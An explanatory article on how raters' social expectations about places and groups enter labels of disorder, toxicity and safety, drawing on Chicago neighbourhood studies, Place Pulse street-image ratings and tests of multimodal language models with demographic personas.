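# How raters' social expectations enter AI judgments of disorder, toxicity and harm

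## What does it mean for a label to carry a rater's expectations?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems that sort images, moderate comments or score answers learn from labels, which are judgments that people attach to examples. Researchers call a person who provides labels, scores or preferences a rater or annotator. Some labels depend almost entirely on the example, such as whether a photograph has a bicycle in it, which most people will agree on. Judgments of disorder, toxicity or harm depend more on the rater, who has to decide what counts and how much of it matters, and who may hold beliefs about the neighbourhood or the speaker before looking closely. Such a belief about a group or place is a social expectation, and it can enter the label along with what the rater saw.

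### From a street photograph to a city map

In *The association of subjective physical disorder and pedestrian volume*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) drew 300 photographs of Shanghai streets at random from an online map service and recruited more than 50 people to compare them in pairs. For each pair, a rater answered a question such as "Which place has given you a stronger sense of disordered architecture?" A ranking algorithm turned the choices into a score from 0 to 10 for each photograph. The researchers then described every photograph by 159 measurements, such as the share of its pixels that show sky, trees or road, and trained models to predict the scores from the measurements. They ran the best models on 60,007 photographs, of which raters had seen only about 1 in 200, and averaged the predictions over squares of 500 metres to map disorder in the core of the city.

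Liu and colleagues' list of what counts as disorder includes illegal buildings and malfunctioning streetlights, but a photograph does not show a building permit, and the researchers kept only images taken in daytime, when streetlights are normally off. A rater who considers either item has to guess, and may well guess differently for a shabby street than for a well-kept one. The researchers did not test what these guesses were based on. They wanted perceptions, and they acknowledge that perceptions can differ from systematic observation. That difference becomes a problem when a planner reads a map of these perceptions as a record of the streets' condition.

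A construct is the quality that researchers want a label to measure, such as disorder in Shanghai, or toxicity or helpfulness elsewhere. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, stress that researchers can't observe a construct directly and have to infer it from things they can observe. They argue that many of the harms attributed to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and its stand-in. Some constructs are also contested, meaning that people dispute the definition itself because applying it takes a value judgment. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of fairness, and disorder is also contested. Liu and colleagues added street vendors to their signs of disorder, but a resident who buys breakfast from one might disagree.

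A classifier assigns items to categories, such as disordered and not disordered. Developers fit it by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions match the labels in the training data as closely as possible. A reward model scores the answers of another AI model, and developers use the scores to train that model. To fit a reward model, they usually take pairs of answers to the same question and adjust its internal numbers until the answer that raters preferred tends to score higher.

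Both procedures use only the labels, with no separate information about the state of the street or the quality of the answer, and the usual accuracy figures have the same limit. In *UPDExplainer*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier of physical disorder on photographs that online volunteers had compared by how safe, lively, boring, wealthy, depressing or beautiful the streets looked. The volunteers never answered a question about disorder. The researchers used about 5,000 photographs with low scores on these attributes as examples of disorder, and 5,000 with high scores as examples of its absence. They then applied the classifier to more than 100,000 images of southern downtown Los Angeles. Its reported accuracy of 79.9 per cent is the rate at which it agreed with the labels. If the volunteers marked a street down because it looked poor, a classifier that does the same becomes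 more accurate by this measure.

### The label equation

Jacobs and Wallach write a single measurement of a person's height as the true height plus an error. With a sound ruler the errors scatter around zero. On dating websites they do not: men and women both overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more, so the error depends on gender. A rating needs a few more terms. The rating that rater *j* gives to item *i* is a weight times what is observable in the item, plus another weight times the social cue attached to it, plus the rater's threshold, plus noise:

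Rᵢⱼ = a·xᵢ + b·sᵢ + tⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The term *x* is what anyone could observe, such as litter or an insult, and *a* is how heavily it counts. The social cue *s* is a feature that signals who is involved, such as a dialect or a neighbourhood's name, and is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The coefficient *b* is how far the cue moves the rating when *x* stays the same. A rater's threshold is how much of something they must see before calling it a problem, and *t* is the resulting shift in their scores, which is positive for a rater who objects to a single piece of litter. Noise, *e*, covers the rest, including slips and tiredness, but it may not be entirely random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a paper on the preferences that developers use to train reward models, argues that the same rater may judge differently as the conditions of the work change.

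The equation is a simplification because it just adds the parts together and gives all raters the same *a* and *b*, which real raters may not have. Averaging their scores won't remove whatever part of *b* they do share. The equation helps separate three reasons why two people might score the same street differently, which the invented numbers below illustrate. Street A has graffiti at level 3 and broken paving at level 1. Street B has graffiti at level 1 and broken paving at level 3. Street C looks exactly like street A, but the caption names a neighbourhood with a bad reputation.

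| Rater | Street A | Street B | Street C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the two levels and ignores the caption | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Has a stricter standard (*t* = 1) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expects disorder in the named neighbourhood (*b* = 2) | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Has different values: graffiti counts half, paving one and a half times | 3 | 5 | 3 |

A stricter standard raises every street's score by the same amount, so their order stays the same. An expectation about facts raises only street C's score, though there is nothing extra to see there. Different values change the order because raters give the same features different weights *a*. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) illustrates a difference in values with a product review that reads "The product arrived late, but the customer service was very helpful". A rater who cares about punctuality labels it negative, one who cares about service labels it positive, and another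 labels it neutral. The paper classifies this as subjectivity bias and warns that a model trained on such labels will make biased predictions. But none of the raters has misread the review or assumed anything about the people in it, so "bias" here means something quite different from the expectation that adds two points to street C's score.

Researchers can estimate terms like these from real ratings. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used social media comments that more than 11,000 people had rated for hatefulness. In their model, the odds that a rater picks the more hateful of two neighbouring answers depend on the comment's own score, the difficulty of the survey question, the step on the answer scale and the rater's "severity". A severe rater has a high threshold and so flags less. They then added a term for each combination of rater and target group, which is close to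 a separate *b* for every rater. They used nine AI language models as new raters, and all nine had a lower threshold for flagging hatefulness than the median human rater. In addition, 82 of the 126 rater-by-group terms were statistically significant, and every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than its general severity would predict.

Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores at the values they had estimated from human ratings, so those group terms measure departures from human raters rather than from the truth. An expectation that most of the human raters shared would already be part of a comment's score and would not show up in the group term. The term also can't separate a belief about a group from a decision to give that group more protection.

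Comparing items in pairs, as the raters in Shanghai did and as raters usually do for reward models, solves one problem and not the other. When the same rater compares items 1 and 2, the choice depends on the difference between two ratings:

R₁ⱼ − R₂ⱼ = a·(x₁ − x₂) + b·(s₁ − s₂) + (e₁ⱼ − e₂ⱼ)

The threshold cancels out because a strict rater is equally strict with both items, but the cue cancels out only if both items carry it. When a rater compares a street in a stigmatised neighbourhood with a street elsewhere, the first street still starts *b* points higher on the disorder scale.

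### How expectation fills in for evidence

A common account of why a cue should move a rating at all treats the rater as someone who combines two uncertain sources, the evidence and a prior expectation, by Bayes's rule. The result is a weighted average in which the less certain source counts for less. *Apathy Is Associated With Reduced Precision of Prior Beliefs About Action Outcomes* uses the standard formula to analyse how people judge where a ball ended up when they had been aiming at a target. In terms of street ratings it reads:

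judgment = w × evidence + (1 − w) × expectation

w = expectation variance ÷ (expectation variance + evidence variance)

Suppose a rater sees evidence worth 3 on a 10-point scale of disorder but expects a 7 from this part of town. If the evidence has a variance (a measure of uncertainty) of 2 and the expectation a variance of 3, the weight on the evidence is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6, and the judgment is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 7 = 4.6. A second rater who sees the same evidence, with the same variances, but expects a 3 rates the street 3.0. The 1.6-point gap comes entirely from their different expectations. If raters in general expect a 7 where the cue is present and a 3 where it is absent, 1.6 is the *b* of the label equation and 0.6 is the *a*. If a rater had the same expectation for every street, all the scores would shift together, and nobody could tell from the ratings whether the shift came from an expectation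 or a threshold.

If we blur the photograph so that the variance of the evidence rises from 2 to 12, the weight on the evidence falls to 3/15 = 0.2, and the rater who expected a 7 gives a rating of 6.2. With a sharp photograph and a variance of 0.5, the same rater gives about 3.6. The rater's expectation is the same in both cases, but it affects the rating more when the evidence is noisier.

Experiments support the direction of this effect better than its exact size. In *Seeing what you want to see*, participants estimated a ball's final position from feedback of low, medium or high uncertainty, and they relied more on their expectations when the feedback was highly uncertain. *Temporal stability of Bayesian belief updating in perceptual decision-making* reports that participants gave the evidence an average weight of 0.63 in one session and 0.65 in a later one. The weights changed as the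 formula predicts when either source became less certain, but they differed from the optimal values in three of the four conditions.

Those tasks had no social content. Judgments of people seem to follow a similar pattern, though the evidence for the mechanism is weaker. *The social-sensory interface* describes studies in which participants were more likely to see a face as White when it appeared above business clothes and as Black when it appeared above a janitor's uniform. The effect grew as the face became more ambiguous. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) cites evidence that listeners' implicit bias correlates with how clear they find foreign-accented speech. *Priors and prejudice*, a review of how group-based expectations affect the perception of faces, emotions and objects, notes that such findings do not point to a single explanation, so the weighted average is best taken as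 a description of how judgments behave.

A vague construct leaves raters room to draw on their expectations, much as a blurred photograph does. A rater who is asked how many rubbish bags are on the pavement can count them, and the area's reputation hardly matters. If the same rater is asked how disordered the street is, three bags could justify a 2 or a 5, so the rater has to choose the score on some other basis, such as the area's reputation. Raters face the same difficulty when they have to judge whether a comment is toxic without seeing the conversation around it.

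A rater can do all of this without disliking anyone. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) sets out economists' distinction between an evaluator who prefers to underrate members of a group and one who holds a mistaken belief about the group's average. In a single round of ratings, both would show up as *b*. Better evidence should separate them, because a belief's influence on the weighted average shrinks towards zero as the evidence becomes more certain, whereas a preference's influence need not shrink.

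In *Seeing Disorder*, the sociologists Sampson and Raudenbush (2004) found that Chicago residents of all races perceived more disorder where minority groups and poverty were concentrated, even after allowing for what trained observers had recorded. In *Neighborhood stigma and the perception of disorder* (2005), they argue that stereotypes may have the most influence when information is ambiguous, and that stereotypes persist even in people who consciously reject prejudice. They cite an experiment in which participants had to decide quickly whether to shoot a target who might be armed. Both Black and white participants shot armed targets faster when the targets were Black.

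An expectation can distort a label even when it is true. Suppose that streets in the named neighbourhood do average 7. A rater who leans towards 7 will then make smaller errors over many streets there than one who goes by the photographs alone. But a tidy street in that neighbourhood that deserves a 3 will still get 4.6 on average, and that score goes into the training data.

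## How do we know that people perceive disorder beyond what is there?

To show that people perceive more disorder than a street contains, researchers need a second record of the street that does not depend on the rater. Criminologists came to need one because of the "broken windows" theory, which James Wilson and George Kelling published in 1982. It holds that minor disorder, such as graffiti or drinking in the street, attracts serious crime because offenders take it as a sign that residents won't intervene. The theory influenced crackdowns on minor disorder in New York and other cities. But much of the supporting evidence came from surveys in which the same residents reported both the disorder and their fear of crime. Sampson and Raudenbush (1999), in *Systematic Social Observation of Public Spaces*, point out that fearful residents report more disorder than their less fearful neighbours.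 A survey could therefore link disorder to fear even if fear led residents to report more disorder, rather than the reverse.

### Filming the streets of Chicago

Their solution was systematic social observation, which the sociologist Albert Reiss had proposed in 1971. Reiss called observation systematic if it follows explicit rules that another team could repeat and the means of observing is independent of the thing observed. In 1995, a vehicle drove slowly down every street in the sampled parts of Chicago while two video cameras filmed both sides and trained observers filled in a log. They covered 23,816 block faces, each one side of a street along a single block. Trained observers later coded a random sample of the tapes for physical disorder, such as litter and abandoned cars, and social disorder, such as public drunkenness.

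The researchers also checked how consistent these records were. A neighbourhood's score could be misleading because disorder varies between the items on the list (there may be graffiti but no litter) and between blocks (one may be much dirtier than the next). They estimated both kinds of error with a statistical model and found that the scores distinguished reliably between neighbourhoods. When they used these scores instead of residents' reports and allowed for other features of the neighbourhood, the link between disorder and crime largely disappeared, except perhaps for robbery.

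For the 2004 study, Sampson and Raudenbush compared the observers' records with what residents thought. Interviewers had surveyed 3,585 adults in 478 block groups (census areas of about 1,300 people) in the same year as the filming. Residents rated litter, graffiti, vacant houses, public drinking, drug selling and groups loitering each as "a big problem", "somewhat of a problem" or "not a problem". *Neighborhood stigma and the perception of disorder* reports that 30 per cent called drug selling a big problem and 13 per cent said the same of vacant houses. The researchers added census figures on poverty and racial composition, and police records of violent crime.

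### Separating the resident from the neighbourhood

A two-level regression suits data like these, in which several people rate the same place. The first level compares residents of the same block group, who live among the same litter and graffiti, to see how much their personal characteristics matter. The second level compares block groups, after allowing for who happened to answer the survey. In simplified form, it is the label equation in two steps:

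Rᵢⱼ = nᵢ + tⱼ + eᵢⱼ

nᵢ = g + a·xᵢ + b·sᵢ + uᵢ

Here *n* is the adjusted level of perceived disorder in block group *i*, *g* is a constant, and *u* is whatever else differs between block groups. The other symbols mean the same as in the label equation. In this case, *x* is observed disorder and the social cue *s* is a proportion, such as the share of residents who are Black. The full model had several terms of each kind, including poverty and the share of Latino residents.

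When observed disorder was the only predictor at the second level of the model, it accounted for 73 per cent of the variation between block groups, so residents were clearly responding to something real. *Dissecting Disorder Perceptions* (Janssen, Oberwittler and Gerstner, 2019) cites simple correlations of about 0.55 from the same Chicago project, which correspond to only about 30 per cent of the variation. Part of the gap probably comes from chance differences between small groups of respondents, which a two-level model separates from real differences between places.

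When Sampson and Raudenbush added poverty and racial composition to their model, the link between observed physical disorder and residents' perceptions disappeared, and the coefficient for social disorder fell by half. Perceived disorder rose with concentrated poverty and with the shares of Black and Latino residents. They conclude that this racial and economic context mattered more than observed disorder.

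Observed disorder had at first seemed to affect perceptions strongly because it tended to be higher in poor and minority areas. The simpler model's estimate of its effect therefore included the effects of poverty and racial composition too. The regression separates these effects using places that don't fit that pattern, such as a mostly Black block group with clean streets. It can't show what would happen if the residents of a street changed and nothing else did.

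### A threshold and an expectation in the same data

Black residents, Latino residents and residents of other races (mainly Asian) reported less disorder than white residents of the same block group. *Neighborhood stigma and the perception of disorder* suggests that people judge by what they are used to. In a segregated city, Black residents of Black areas will on average have seen more disorder than white residents of white areas, so they may need to see more of it before calling it a problem. This is a difference in thresholds, the *t* of the label equation. Women and younger residents reported more disorder than men and older residents of the same block group.

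Yet both Black and white residents reported more disorder as the Black share of the block group rose, even when observed disorder stayed the same. The *b* in the equation represents this effect. It would be easy to miss when comparing simple averages, because respondents in mostly Black areas are mostly Black, and their higher threshold for reporting disorder lowers the average.

The comparison between racial groups also tested whether hostility explained the results. If people reported more disorder in Black areas because they disliked Black people, racial composition should have affected white, Latino and Asian residents more than Black residents. Black residents also reported more disorder in Black areas, as would be expected if everyone in the city had absorbed the same stereotype.

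The value of *b* was not the same for everyone, and Latino residents responded most strongly. Where fewer than a quarter of residents were Black, their ratings were essentially the same as those of white residents. Above that level the two groups' ratings began to diverge, and where at least three-quarters were Black, Latino residents reported significantly more disorder. The economist Glenn Loury suggested that this was because many Latino residents of Chicago were recent immigrants, who quickly learn about the racial hierarchy of the United States but have had less experience to check the stereotype against. Comparing recent and long-settled immigrants would be one way to test this.

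### Perceived crime

The survey's wording makes it unclear whether a resident who calls litter a big problem overestimates how much there is, or knows the amount and finds it more worrying in that setting. Crime allows a closer comparison, since a survey can ask how much of it there is and the police keep a count. Quillian and Pager (2001), in *Black Neighbors, Higher Crime?*, matched residents' views of crime in their own neighbourhoods with census data and police statistics in Chicago, Seattle and Baltimore. The Chicago survey, from 1978, asked how much crime there was, as well as how safe residents felt and how big a problem street crime was.

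In Chicago, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) in the percentage of young Black men was associated with an increase of 0.3 standard deviations in perceived crime. After the researchers controlled for the police crime rate, the share of respondents who had been victims of crime, and local incomes, the association fell to 0.23, while the association for the police crime rate was only 0.09. Controlling for complaints about noise and insults in the street weakened the association with young Black men by about another 15 per cent, and controlling for trained raters' scores of the area's appearance hardly changed it. In Baltimore, the percentage of Black residents also predicted perceived crime after the researchers controlled for how run-down trained raters had found the area. In Seattle, however, the crime rate predicted perceived crime somewhat more strongly than racial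 composition did.

The three cities differed in whose perceptions changed. In Chicago, Quillian and Pager found no significant difference between Black and white residents, though few white respondents lived in Black neighbourhoods. In Seattle, the coefficient for young Black men was 0.107 for white residents and, by subtraction, only 0.016 for Black residents. The difference in Baltimore was similar but only borderline statistically significant. These results fit poorly with a stereotype that affects everyone equally, and suggest that the pattern among Black residents of Chicago may not hold in other cities.

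Quillian and Pager considered whether white residents simply had a lower threshold for calling crime a problem. If so, white residents' ratings should rise faster than Black residents' ratings as actual crime rises, but the researchers did not find this pattern. They also suspect that their estimates for white residents are too low. People who strongly associate Black neighbours with crime tend to avoid mixed neighbourhoods or move out, so surveys of those neighbourhoods miss them.

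People's perceptions also reflect actual crime. In *Resident Perceptions of Crime*, Hipp used American housing surveys from 1976 to 2000 and found that residents' perceptions were most strongly related to the official rate of violent crime in their area.

### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

Janssen and colleagues use the term "perception bias" for the gap between residents' assessments of disorder and systematic observations. The earlier studies they review had mixed results on whether ethnic composition predicts this gap. Drakulich found that the shares of Black, Latino and Asian residents were its strongest neighbourhood-level predictors in Seattle. Elo and colleagues found that ethnic composition mattered for perceived social disorder in Philadelphia, but not for physical disorder. Franzini and colleagues in Baltimore, and Jackson and colleagues in England and Wales, found that economic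 disadvantage predicted the gap and ethnic composition did not.

*Race, Crime, and Lending Risk in Chicago* describes racial composition as generally a stronger predictor of perceived disorder and crime than observed conditions. This fairly summarizes the 2004 study but overstates the evidence as a whole. Poverty and minority population often go together, so a modest difference between two samples could change which one is the stronger predictor in a regression. Even where poverty is the better predictor, residents may still be using signs of poverty to infer more disorder than they see.

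In a study of 140 small neighbourhoods in two German cities, Janssen and colleagues found that the effect of minority concentration on perceived disorder depended on how much contact residents had with other ethnic groups and how hostile they were to foreigners. This complicates the conclusion from Chicago that hostility was not needed, because attitudes can still affect how much a stereotype influences someone.

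Wickes, Hipp and colleagues (2013), in *"Seeing" Minorities and Perceptions of Disorder*, surveyed nearly 10,000 residents of 297 neighbourhoods in two Australian cities. They argue that a neighbourhood's composition can influence people only through what they believe it to be, so they used residents' own estimates and objective indicators of ethnic difference to gauge how far each resident overstated or understated the presence of minorities. Residents who overstated it also perceived more disorder, though less so in neighbourhoods where people trusted one another and worked together. The direction of cause is uncertain because, as Quillian and Pager warn about similar surveys, people who think their area has a lot of crime may overestimate its minority population as a result.

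An experiment can test whether the people on a street affect how disorderly it looks by changing the people in a picture and keeping the street the same. Yang and Pao did this in a laboratory study in Taiwan, described by Janssen and colleagues. Participants were more likely to view a street as disorderly when the image showed lower-class migrants than when it showed native residents. Because the street was the same, the result can't be explained by differences between streets, which a neighbourhood survey can't rule out. The experiment can't show how large the effect is for people who walk down a street every day.

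A photograph of a street can also suggest who lives there, even if it shows no people. Researchers showed students at a university in the south-western United States a photograph of graffiti, a religious mural and two vans, and asked them to complete a sentence about the neighbourhood. About 57 per cent described it as unsafe or as having a crime problem. About 27 per cent said it was a minority neighbourhood, usually a Latino one, and half of those also mentioned crime, danger or neglect. The students had some basis for inferring the residents' ethnicity, because the mural showed the Virgin Mary and several of them cited it. But they knew nothing about the area beyond the photograph, like someone who labels street images for a classifier. The researchers had no second photograph without the mural, so they could not measure how much the mural affected judgments of crime.

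### Objections to the comparison with observers

Residents may know things that a passing camera can't record, such as which vacant house attracts drug dealers. If such hidden problems were more common in Black areas, residents would be right to report more disorder there than the observers did. To test this, Sampson and Raudenbush used a 2002 survey of people with positions in business, education, religion, politics, policing and community organisations. They selected 725 who had answered the same questions about disorder and had responsibilities in the study areas but lived elsewhere.

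The leaders' ratings rose with observed disorder and with residents' ratings. Even after the researchers controlled for both, leaders reported more disorder where more residents were Black and, to a lesser extent, where more were Latino. Residents' private knowledge is a poor explanation for the remaining difference, because it should already be reflected in their ratings. But the leaders could have had inside knowledge from their work, and some streets may have changed in the seven years between the filming and the leaders' answers.

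A later result is more open to the objection. Janssen and colleagues cite Sampson's finding that perceived disorder predicted a neighbourhood's poverty seven years later better than observed disorder or crime did. Sampson takes this to mean that a bad reputation is partly self-fulfilling, because it drives away residents and investment. But residents might also have noticed early signs of decline that the observers missed, and the prediction alone does not show which happened.

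The cameras filmed only between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., so they would have missed a street that is quiet at noon and full of drunken fights at midnight. If the timing matters, observers and residents should agree less about social disorder, which comes and goes, than about physical disorder, which stays. The correlations that Janssen and colleagues collected fit this in two cities out of three:

| City | Physical disorder | Social disorder |
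|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Hamburg | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Chicago | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Agreement on social disorder could also be lower because a group of young men on a corner is harder to interpret than a pile of rubbish, so expectations have more influence on the judgment. The night-time objection has limited force for Chicago. The researchers had police records of violent crime at all hours and counts of bars and liquor stores, which should capture some of what happens after dark. Three of the six survey questions also concerned physical disorder, such as graffiti and vacant houses, which can be seen during the day as well.

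Measurement error is harder to dismiss. The census counts racial composition fairly accurately, while observers measure disorder with some error. If disorder really is more common in Black areas, racial composition will help predict the disorder that observers missed. The regression will then show a separate effect of racial composition even if it doesn't influence people's perceptions.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that residents perceive true disorder perfectly and ignore race, that true disorder correlates at 0.6 with the Black share of the population, and that 80 per cent of the variation in observers' scores reflects true disorder. A regression will then estimate an effect of 0.80 standard deviations for observed disorder and 0.17 for racial composition, even though the true effect of racial composition is zero.

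Error of this kind could therefore have inflated the Chicago estimate. But in this example, racial composition would look stronger than observed disorder only if less than 36 per cent of the variation in observers' scores reflected real differences in disorder. If the correlation were 0.8 instead, the threshold would be 64 per cent. The high reliability that Sampson and Raudenbush reported in 1999 makes errors that large less likely. However, they calculated it for census tracts, which are about three times the size of the block groups in the later study, and scores for smaller areas usually contain more error.

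A reliable score can still depend on a debatable list of what counts as disorder. Sampson and Raudenbush define social disorder as behaviour "usually involving strangers and considered threatening", and their examples include rowdy groups of young men. Somebody had to decide that such groups belong on the list, and an observer has to decide when a group is rowdy. Explicit rules make observers more likely to agree, but they don't make the list neutral. In the study with students, one photograph showed two performers on a Seattle street. A few students called them beggars or panhandlers, while many saw musicians and entertainers.

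The comparison between neighbourhoods still works with an imperfect list, provided that observers apply it in the same way everywhere. It then shows that people report more disorder in some places than in others with the same score. But if the list omits something that bothers residents and is more common in Black areas, the regression will wrongly attribute their complaints to racial composition.

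The choice of items on the list can also reflect an expectation. *Neighborhood stigma and the perception of disorder* notes that people in poor areas often have to drink or spend time with friends in public, while people in richer areas can do the same things at home. A list that counts public drinking therefore gives the poorer street a higher disorder score even if its residents drink no more. Researchers who adjust for observed disorder treat that part of the difference as a fact about the street, so they may underestimate the effect of expectations.

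## Do AI systems that judge streets and neighbourhoods repeat the pattern?

The Chicago survey asked residents about their own neighbourhoods, but AI systems that rate streets have mostly learned from the ratings of strangers who saw only a photograph of the place. Many of those ratings come from Place Pulse, a website built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The Collaborative Image of The City* (Salesses, Schechtner and Hidalgo, 2013) describes how visitors to the site saw two street scenes, drawn at random from 4,136 images of New York, Boston, Linz and Salzburg, and clicked on one to answer a question such as "Which place looks safer?" The website did not reveal where the images came from. A total of 7,872 people from 91 countries cast 208,738 votes.

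To turn the votes into scores, the researchers started from the share of its comparisons that an image won, *W*, and the share it lost, *L*. An image might win often only because it met weak opponents, so they adjusted for the opposition:

Q = (10/3) × (W + average W of the images it beat − average L of the images it lost to + 1)

The constants make the score run from 0 to 10. An image that won 60 per cent of its comparisons, beat images that won 50 per cent of theirs, and lost to images that lost 30 per cent of theirs would score (10/3) × (0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 + 1) = 6.

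Hiding the location kept a neighbourhood's name from influencing the votes, but the photographs still contained social cues. Scores for looking upper-class accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in scores for looking safe. This correlation could arise because raters take peeling paint as a sign of poverty and poverty as a sign of danger, or because they correctly notice that richer streets have better lighting. The safety scores did contain some information about crime, since they correlated with homicides in New York after the researchers controlled for income, population, area and age, though not for racial composition.

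### From votes to a model

In *Deep Learning the City*, Dubey, Naik and colleagues (2016) expanded the website to 110,988 images of 56 cities and collected 1.17 million comparisons from 81,630 volunteers. This dataset, Place Pulse 2.0, covers six qualities: safe, lively, boring, wealthy, depressing and beautiful. Hu and colleagues' disorder classifier relied on comparisons of the same six qualities.

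Each image had an average of only 3.35 comparisons per question, but the usual ranking method needs 24 to 36 for a stable score. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict which of two photographs volunteers would choose. One version also scored each photograph, and whenever the losing image scored higher than the winner, training penalised the network by the square of the difference. A network trained this way can rate a street that no volunteer has seen, using whatever visual features went with being chosen elsewhere.

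Dubey and colleagues did not record the volunteers' age, gender or ethnicity. They relied on a test from the earlier study by Salesses and colleagues, in which about three-quarters of the participants were men. Salesses and colleagues had compared the scores of men and women, younger and older participants, and people inside and outside the United States. In each case, the two groups' scores correlated about as well as those of two random groups of the same size. Dubey and colleagues took this as a sign that the data had no significant cultural bias.

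That conclusion goes too far. If both groups share an expectation, their scores correlate just as well as if neither had it, and the researchers did not compare racial groups. The test also could not detect a difference in thresholds, because thresholds cancel out in pairwise comparisons. *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities* (Quintana, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a later study, did find differences between groups.

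### Asking about rubbish instead of safety

Narrower questions leave less room for raters' own expectations. Hwang, Dahir and colleagues (2023), in *Curating Training Data for Reliable Large-Scale Visual Data Analysis*, divided the labelling of rubbish in street images into simple tasks and pairwise comparisons. They then compared the results with ratings they had obtained in a controlled setting, much as the Chicago researchers had compared residents with trained observers. They report generally high reliability, along with sources of error that limit it.

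In a companion project, Hwang and Naik (2023, *Unrestricted data and statistical code*) applied a model trained on such labels to millions of images of Boston, Detroit and Los Angeles from 2007 to 2020, a method they call systematic social observation at scale. The model's estimates correlated with some of the expected demographic characteristics but not others, and the pattern varied by city. This is mildly reassuring, because a model that had only learned to recognise poor or minority neighbourhoods should show a more uniform pattern. But a correlation with demographics could also reflect real conditions, for instance where a city collects rubbish less often in poor areas.

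Asking raters about a concrete object doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape*, pairs of raters looked at the same street segments in two kinds of online imagery. They agreed closely on whether there was a bus stop, with kappa values of 0.79 and 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For perceived safety, kappa was 0.34 with one kind of imagery and −0.05 with the other, Google Street View. The raters also gave the same answer about the *amount* of rubbish on only 55 and 35 per cent of segments. Rubbish is easy to see, but raters have to decide where "a little" ends and "a lot" begins. A pairwise comparison avoids that decision.

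*Neighborhood conditions in a Swedish context* reports substantial agreement between raters on how dangerous a neighbourhood was, but only moderate agreement on physical disorder. Raters could have agreed about danger because they saw the same evidence or because they shared an idea of what a dangerous area looks like, so high agreement alone doesn't prove that their ratings were accurate.

### Multimodal models and the Place Pulse images

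Newer systems can rate a street without any training on street ratings. A multimodal model is trained on huge amounts of text and images, so a user can show it a scene and ask whether the scene looks safe. Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, asked four models this question about images of the 56 cities in Place Pulse 2.0. They tested two proprietary models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and the much smaller LLaVA 1.6 7B.

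The researchers measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of scenes a model calls safe that are labelled safe) and recall (the share of scenes labelled safe that the model calls safe). The F1 scores ranged from 65 to 69 per cent, which the researchers describe as reasonably good. However, 51 per cent of the scenes were labelled unsafe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have a recall of 100 per cent, a precision of about 49 per cent and an F1 of up to about 66 per cent.

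The comparison between cities is better evidence that the models respond to the images. The models called more scenes unsafe in cities where more scenes were labelled unsafe (correlations of 0.60 to 0.71). But their answers varied much less from city to city than the labels did. When the share labelled unsafe was 10 percentage points higher, the share a model called unsafe was only 2.3 to 6.1 points higher. Overall, the models called between 5.5 per cent (LLaVA) and 24.9 per cent (Gemini) of scenes unsafe.

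So if anything, these models judge streets too leniently rather than simply copying human alarm, though how leniently depends on where the researchers set the cutoff between safe and unsafe. The Place Pulse volunteers only said which of two scenes looked safer, so Beneduce and colleagues had to choose a cutoff score. A lower one would have made the models look less lenient. Similarly, Quintana and colleagues found that machine-learning models trained on existing global datasets overestimate positive qualities of streets and underestimate negative ones, compared with people's responses.

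F1 was also much lower for cities in the Global South (42 to 52 per cent) than for cities in the Global North (71 to 74 per cent). Most of the errors call a scene safe when its label is "unsafe", so the gap does not by itself show prejudice against southern cities. Such errors are more common where more scenes are labelled unsafe, and Place Pulse volunteers rated southern cities as less safe on average.

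Beneduce and colleagues point out that the volunteers came mostly from the Global North, so the labels may reflect how cities in the Global South look to outsiders. However, 22.4 per cent of the users came from India, the second-largest share after the United States, at 31.4 per cent. Even so, few volunteers can have known the streets they were judging. If they rated streets in the Global South as less safe because they looked unfamiliar or poor, a model that called those streets safe would lose points for avoiding the volunteers' mistake. Nobody compared the labels with a record of actual danger, so the gap in F1 doesn't show whether the volunteers or the model was right.

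### Whose view is the neutral answer?

To find out whose perspective the models' answers resembled, Beneduce and colleagues repeated the question with the same images but added an opening sentence that assigned the model a persona, such as a woman or an elderly person. All four models called more scenes unsafe when given a female persona than a male one. The difference was 3.7 percentage points for LLaVA and 22.1 for GPT-5.1. Without a persona, the models' answers matched the male persona's on 94 to 97 per cent of images and the female persona's on 74 to 94 per cent.

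The researchers conclude that the models' default is not demographically neutral. The agreement figures support this less strongly than they appear to, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because agreement depends on how often each persona answers "unsafe". GPT-5.1 called 18.7 per cent of scenes unsafe with no persona, 24.5 per cent as a man and 46.5 per cent as a woman. The male persona's answers were bound to agree more with the default because that persona changed the rate of "unsafe" answers much less. The results suggest that the models treat a male observer as the ordinary case, but not that they judge streets as men actually do.

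The personas for race give another reason for caution. When three of the four models answered as a Black or African American observer, the share of scenes they called unsafe was 10 to 22 percentage points higher than by default, while Gemini's share was slightly lower. In Chicago, though, Black residents had reported less disorder than white residents of the same block group. Disorder and safety are different constructs, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But a persona's answers show what a model associates with a group, and researchers would still have to ask the group's members what they think.

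In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash describe and score 3,000 street scenes, once with a neutral prompt and once from the perspective of each of seven regions. The neutral descriptions were closest to those written from the perspective of Europe and Northern America. The average difference in meaning, where 0 means identical, was 0.134 for that perspective and 0.174 for the other six. The scores showed the same pattern, and changing the perspective affected scores for wealth and safety more than scores for beauty.

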